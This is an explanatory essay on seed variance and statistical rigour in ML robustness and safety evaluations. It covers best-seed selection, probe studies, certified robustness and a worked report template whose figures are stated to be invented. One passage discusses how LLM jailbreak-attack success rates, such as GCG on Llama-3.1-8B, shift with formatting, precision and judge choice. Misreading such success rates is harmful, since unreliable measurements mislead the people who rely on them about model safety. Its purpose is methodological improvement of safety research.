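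In the analysis by Juneja and colleagues, the group of runs that did better on the lexical overlap items did worse on the constituent items, so doing better on one kind of item doesn't mean a run is more robust in general.

Jordan found the same pattern in images. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 points on new photographs from the same source and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. He says the reason is unknown. Underspecification is a plausible explanation, since training on photographs doesn't determine how a classifier should treat sketches.

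### Keeping the best seed

Many researchers train with several seeds and keep the run with the best validation score. Bethard classifies this as a safe use of seeds, because a seed is a setting like any other and the choice doesn't involve the test data. But choosing a seed this way helps only if the runs really differ and the validation score shows which ones are better.

For BERT-base on MRPC, the seeds that ranked in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Even perfect selection of the top 15% would have gained only about 0.33 points, if scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 0.21 points. Choosing a seed by validation score makes more sense for BERT-large, where validation and test scores were more strongly correlated.

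When researchers use a validation set to pick a run, that run's result on an adversarial set depends on what the validation set contains. Standard accuracy is nearly useless for picking a run that will do well on HANS, because its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07 in the study by D'Amour and colleagues. Validating on some of the overlap templates would probably help with the others. The researchers would then need new templates for the final test, and they couldn't claim that the chosen run is robust to anything else.

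Kramár and colleagues measured how much their probes improved when they chose the seed by validation loss. They trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest loss, a weighted average of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. Compared with the seed whose validation loss was the median, the chosen seed had a test loss that was 0.003 lower for the median design and 0.008 lower on average. Replacing a simple linear probe with the best design lowered test loss by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025. The gain from choosing the seed was therefore about a thirteenth (median) to a fifth (average) of the gain from choosing the design.

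The validation prompts differed from the test prompts by design, and very long prompts appeared only in the test set. Kramár and colleagues suspect that a validation set closer to the test set might have led to better choices, because the best seed on the test set often did much better than the one they had chosen. But that difference overstates the possible gain, since the best of 100 seeds on any test set scores highest partly by chance.

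When a method includes choosing among 100 seeds, a fair comparison has to repeat that choice for each design. Kramár and colleagues simulated this by resampling the seeds of two designs, picking the seed with the best validation result for each, and comparing their test losses. Their chosen design beat an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the simulated comparisons, but it effectively tied with a design found by an automatic search, winning only 51%.

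When the simulation draws 100 times with replacement from 100 seeds, it includes the seed with the best validation loss 63% of the time. The test losses of a few seeds therefore decide most of the comparisons, and training new sets of 100 seeds could give less certain results.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) argues against keeping the best seed. Le and Cao trained ten small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. They then measured each classifier's certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change below a certain size alters the classifier's answer. Across the digit classifiers, the standard deviation was only 0.06 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for certified robustness on 100 images. For the frost classifiers, the figures were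 0.2 and up to 11.8 points.

Le and Cao tested whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the ten classifiers' results between the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits, but between 0.31 and 0.83 for frost, depending on the size of the changes. They conclude that a seed that does well on one test set can't be relied on to do well on a second.

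The digit results don't support that conclusion, since the best classifiers on one half were also the best on the other. The frost results are too uncertain to settle it. With ten classifiers, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Small halves also weaken the correlation. If the classifiers' underlying differences stayed the same, a correlation of 0.31 between halves of 50 images would rise to about 0.9 between halves of 1,000. Le and Cao are right, though, that the score used to pick a seed overstates its robustness, so the chosen classifier needs a test on new images.

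### What papers report

Bethard read 85 articles from an archive of language-processing research, published between 2015 and 2021, and classified how they used seeds:

| Use of seeds | His verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model on validation data | Safe | 12 |
| Combining several models' votes | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Using a single fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
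| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

By this count, 48 of the 85 articles used seeds in a risky way. Bethard thinks the true share is higher, because his search found only articles that mention a "random seed", and articles that don't mention one probably used a single seed. But his two risky categories are very different. A single seed doesn't show how much the score would change after retraining, while ten seeds with fixed settings show part of the variation and can still support a claim about those settings.

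Seeds are one of several sources of noise in current safety research. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test attacks on language models and defences against them. Common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

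Small technical choices also affect the results. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded on 71% to 85% of prompts, depending on the conversation format, the model's numerical precision and which characters the attack could use. A careful researcher might make any of these choices. Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judge models on more than five million responses and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks. A standard deviation over seeds would include none of this variation if every run used the same prompts, software and judge.

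Beyer and colleagues recommend larger test sets, full documentation of such choices, equal budgets for the attacks under comparison, and more than one judge. They also recommend testing defences on harmless prompts and having a person check about 100 of the judge's verdicts for each new method. Their closing recommendations don't include retraining a defence with new seeds, which would also be needed to support a claim about the defence as a training method.

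Some papers base their main results on one seed and measure the variation separately. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. They repeated part of the experiment with five seeds. The table shows results on SciQ, a set of science questions, for probes that read either the middle or the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

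| Training data | Middle layer, one seed | Middle layer, five seeds | Last layer, one seed | Last layer, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.57 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.08 ± 0.12 |
| Datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | −0.33 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds. It grows as the training data become less like the test data, so single-seed results are least reliable where they matter most to a claim about robustness. After training on a different task, the middle layer leads by 0.31 with five seeds, which is still a clear lead but less than half the 0.68 measured with one seed.

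For the middle-layer probe, averaging over three datasets lowered the standard deviation in the hardest setting to 0.05, which Stacey and colleagues take as support for their single-seed results. This is reasonable for their main conclusion, that probes get much worse on unfamiliar data, but it isn't enough to rank similar methods. In their main results for short answers, six methods score between 0.20 and 0.24 with Llama after training on a different task. The five-seed experiment covered only one kind of probe, so we don't know how much those six scores vary between seeds.

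Zhou, Nie and colleagues propose reporting the independent and covariance terms along with the total variance. This takes no extra training if the researchers have saved each run's answers. A reader can then see whether more test items of the same kind would make the score steadier, or whether the runs really differ.

### When many runs cost too much

Training a large guard model ten times for each method takes a lot of compute, and repeating the attacks takes more. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, a common attack, requires 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its standard settings. They concede that small experiments let researchers with little money try out ideas quickly, and that 50 prompts can be enough if the effect is large. Stacey and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU hours for their probes, and five seeds for each would have taken about 50,000.

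These costs are a good reason to run fewer experiments, but they don't make one run stronger evidence about a training method. Researchers who can afford only one run can still make a claim about that checkpoint, which requires more test examples but no retraining. If they want to make a claim about the method, there are some cheaper options:

- **Repeat only the decisive comparison.** Five seeds for the two leading methods on the least familiar test set are more useful than two seeds for everything. The researchers should choose this comparison before they see the results, or repeat it with entirely new runs, because the leader after a single run is probably partly lucky.
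- **Retrain only the small parts.** Kramár and colleagues could train 100 probes of each design because a probe is tiny compared with Gemini. The resulting variation doesn't include what would change if Google trained Gemini again.
- **Publish every run's answers.** Beyer and colleagues point out that when a paper saves money by testing on its own selection of prompts, later researchers have to rerun all the older methods on that selection. Published answers on a complete test set let them reuse the old runs.

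Measuring the variation on a small model instead is unreliable, because larger models' scores don't consistently vary more or less between runs.

Jordan gives a formula for estimating the variance of accuracy between runs without repeating any. For a task with two classes, the variance is approximately the error rate divided by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of test examples. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 examples gives a standard deviation of √(0.10/2,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points. The formula predicted the variation very accurately on 511 two-class tasks made from one set of images.

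The formula that estimates the standard deviation between runs from the error rate and test set size assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group and hardly differ in true accuracy. Calibration here means that among texts that 30% of the runs label unsafe, for example, about 30% are really unsafe. Adversarial sets can violate both assumptions, since their designers look for items that most classifiers get wrong in the same way. For BERT-base on HANS, with 37.7% errors on 30,000 items, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.25 points, but the actual one was 1.51, six times as large. The formula is useful for standard test sets, but on adversarial sets it can make a meaningless gap look significant.

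### A report template

The following template uses the invented comparison of classifiers A and B, with five runs each. The additional details are also invented.

| Entry | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A gives higher average accuracy than method B on film reviews that people have edited to reverse the sentiment. The claim covers new runs and new reviews, but only one pretrained model. |
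| Runs | Five per method, each with a new seed and a new sample of training reviews. No run failed, and the results include every run. |
| Settings searched | 20 random combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each method, from the same ranges. |
| Selection rule | For each method, the settings with the highest accuracy on 2,000 ordinary development reviews. Last checkpoint of each run, decision threshold of 0.5. The edited reviews played no part in any choice. |
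| Items and clusters | 1,000 texts in 100 clusters. Each cluster contains ten edited versions of one review. Three people checked every label. |
| Every run's score | A: 66, 70, 72, 73, 75%. B: 67, 69, 70, 71, 72%. |
| Mean and standard deviation across runs | A: 71.2% and 3.4 points. B: 69.8% and 1.9 points. |
| Parts of the standard deviation | A: 0.9 independent, 3.3 covariance. B: 0.9 independent, 1.7 covariance. |
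| Gap and 95% interval | 1.4 points, from −3.2 to 6.0. The standard error is 1.8 points from runs and 1.2 from clusters, or 2.1 combined. |
| Other test sets tried | Two, with full results in the appendix. |
| Published files | Each run's answer to each text, the training code and the weights of all ten classifiers. |
| Conclusion | The experiment doesn't show which method is better. |

For a claim about one checkpoint, the researchers would name the checkpoint, leave out the entries on variation between runs, and compute the interval from the two classifiers' answers to the same texts, with the texts still grouped by cluster.

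The individual scores are useful to readers with other needs. A has both the best and the worst run, so it might suit someone who can train several classifiers and test them on new edited reviews. Five runs are too few to show that A varies more than B.

The covariance part of the standard deviation is much larger than the independent part, so adding more edited versions of similar reviews would hardly make either method's scores steadier. Running each method 25 times would shrink the margin around the gap from 4.6 points to about 2.8, but that is still twice the gap. To detect a difference of 1.4 points, the researchers would also need many more original reviews.
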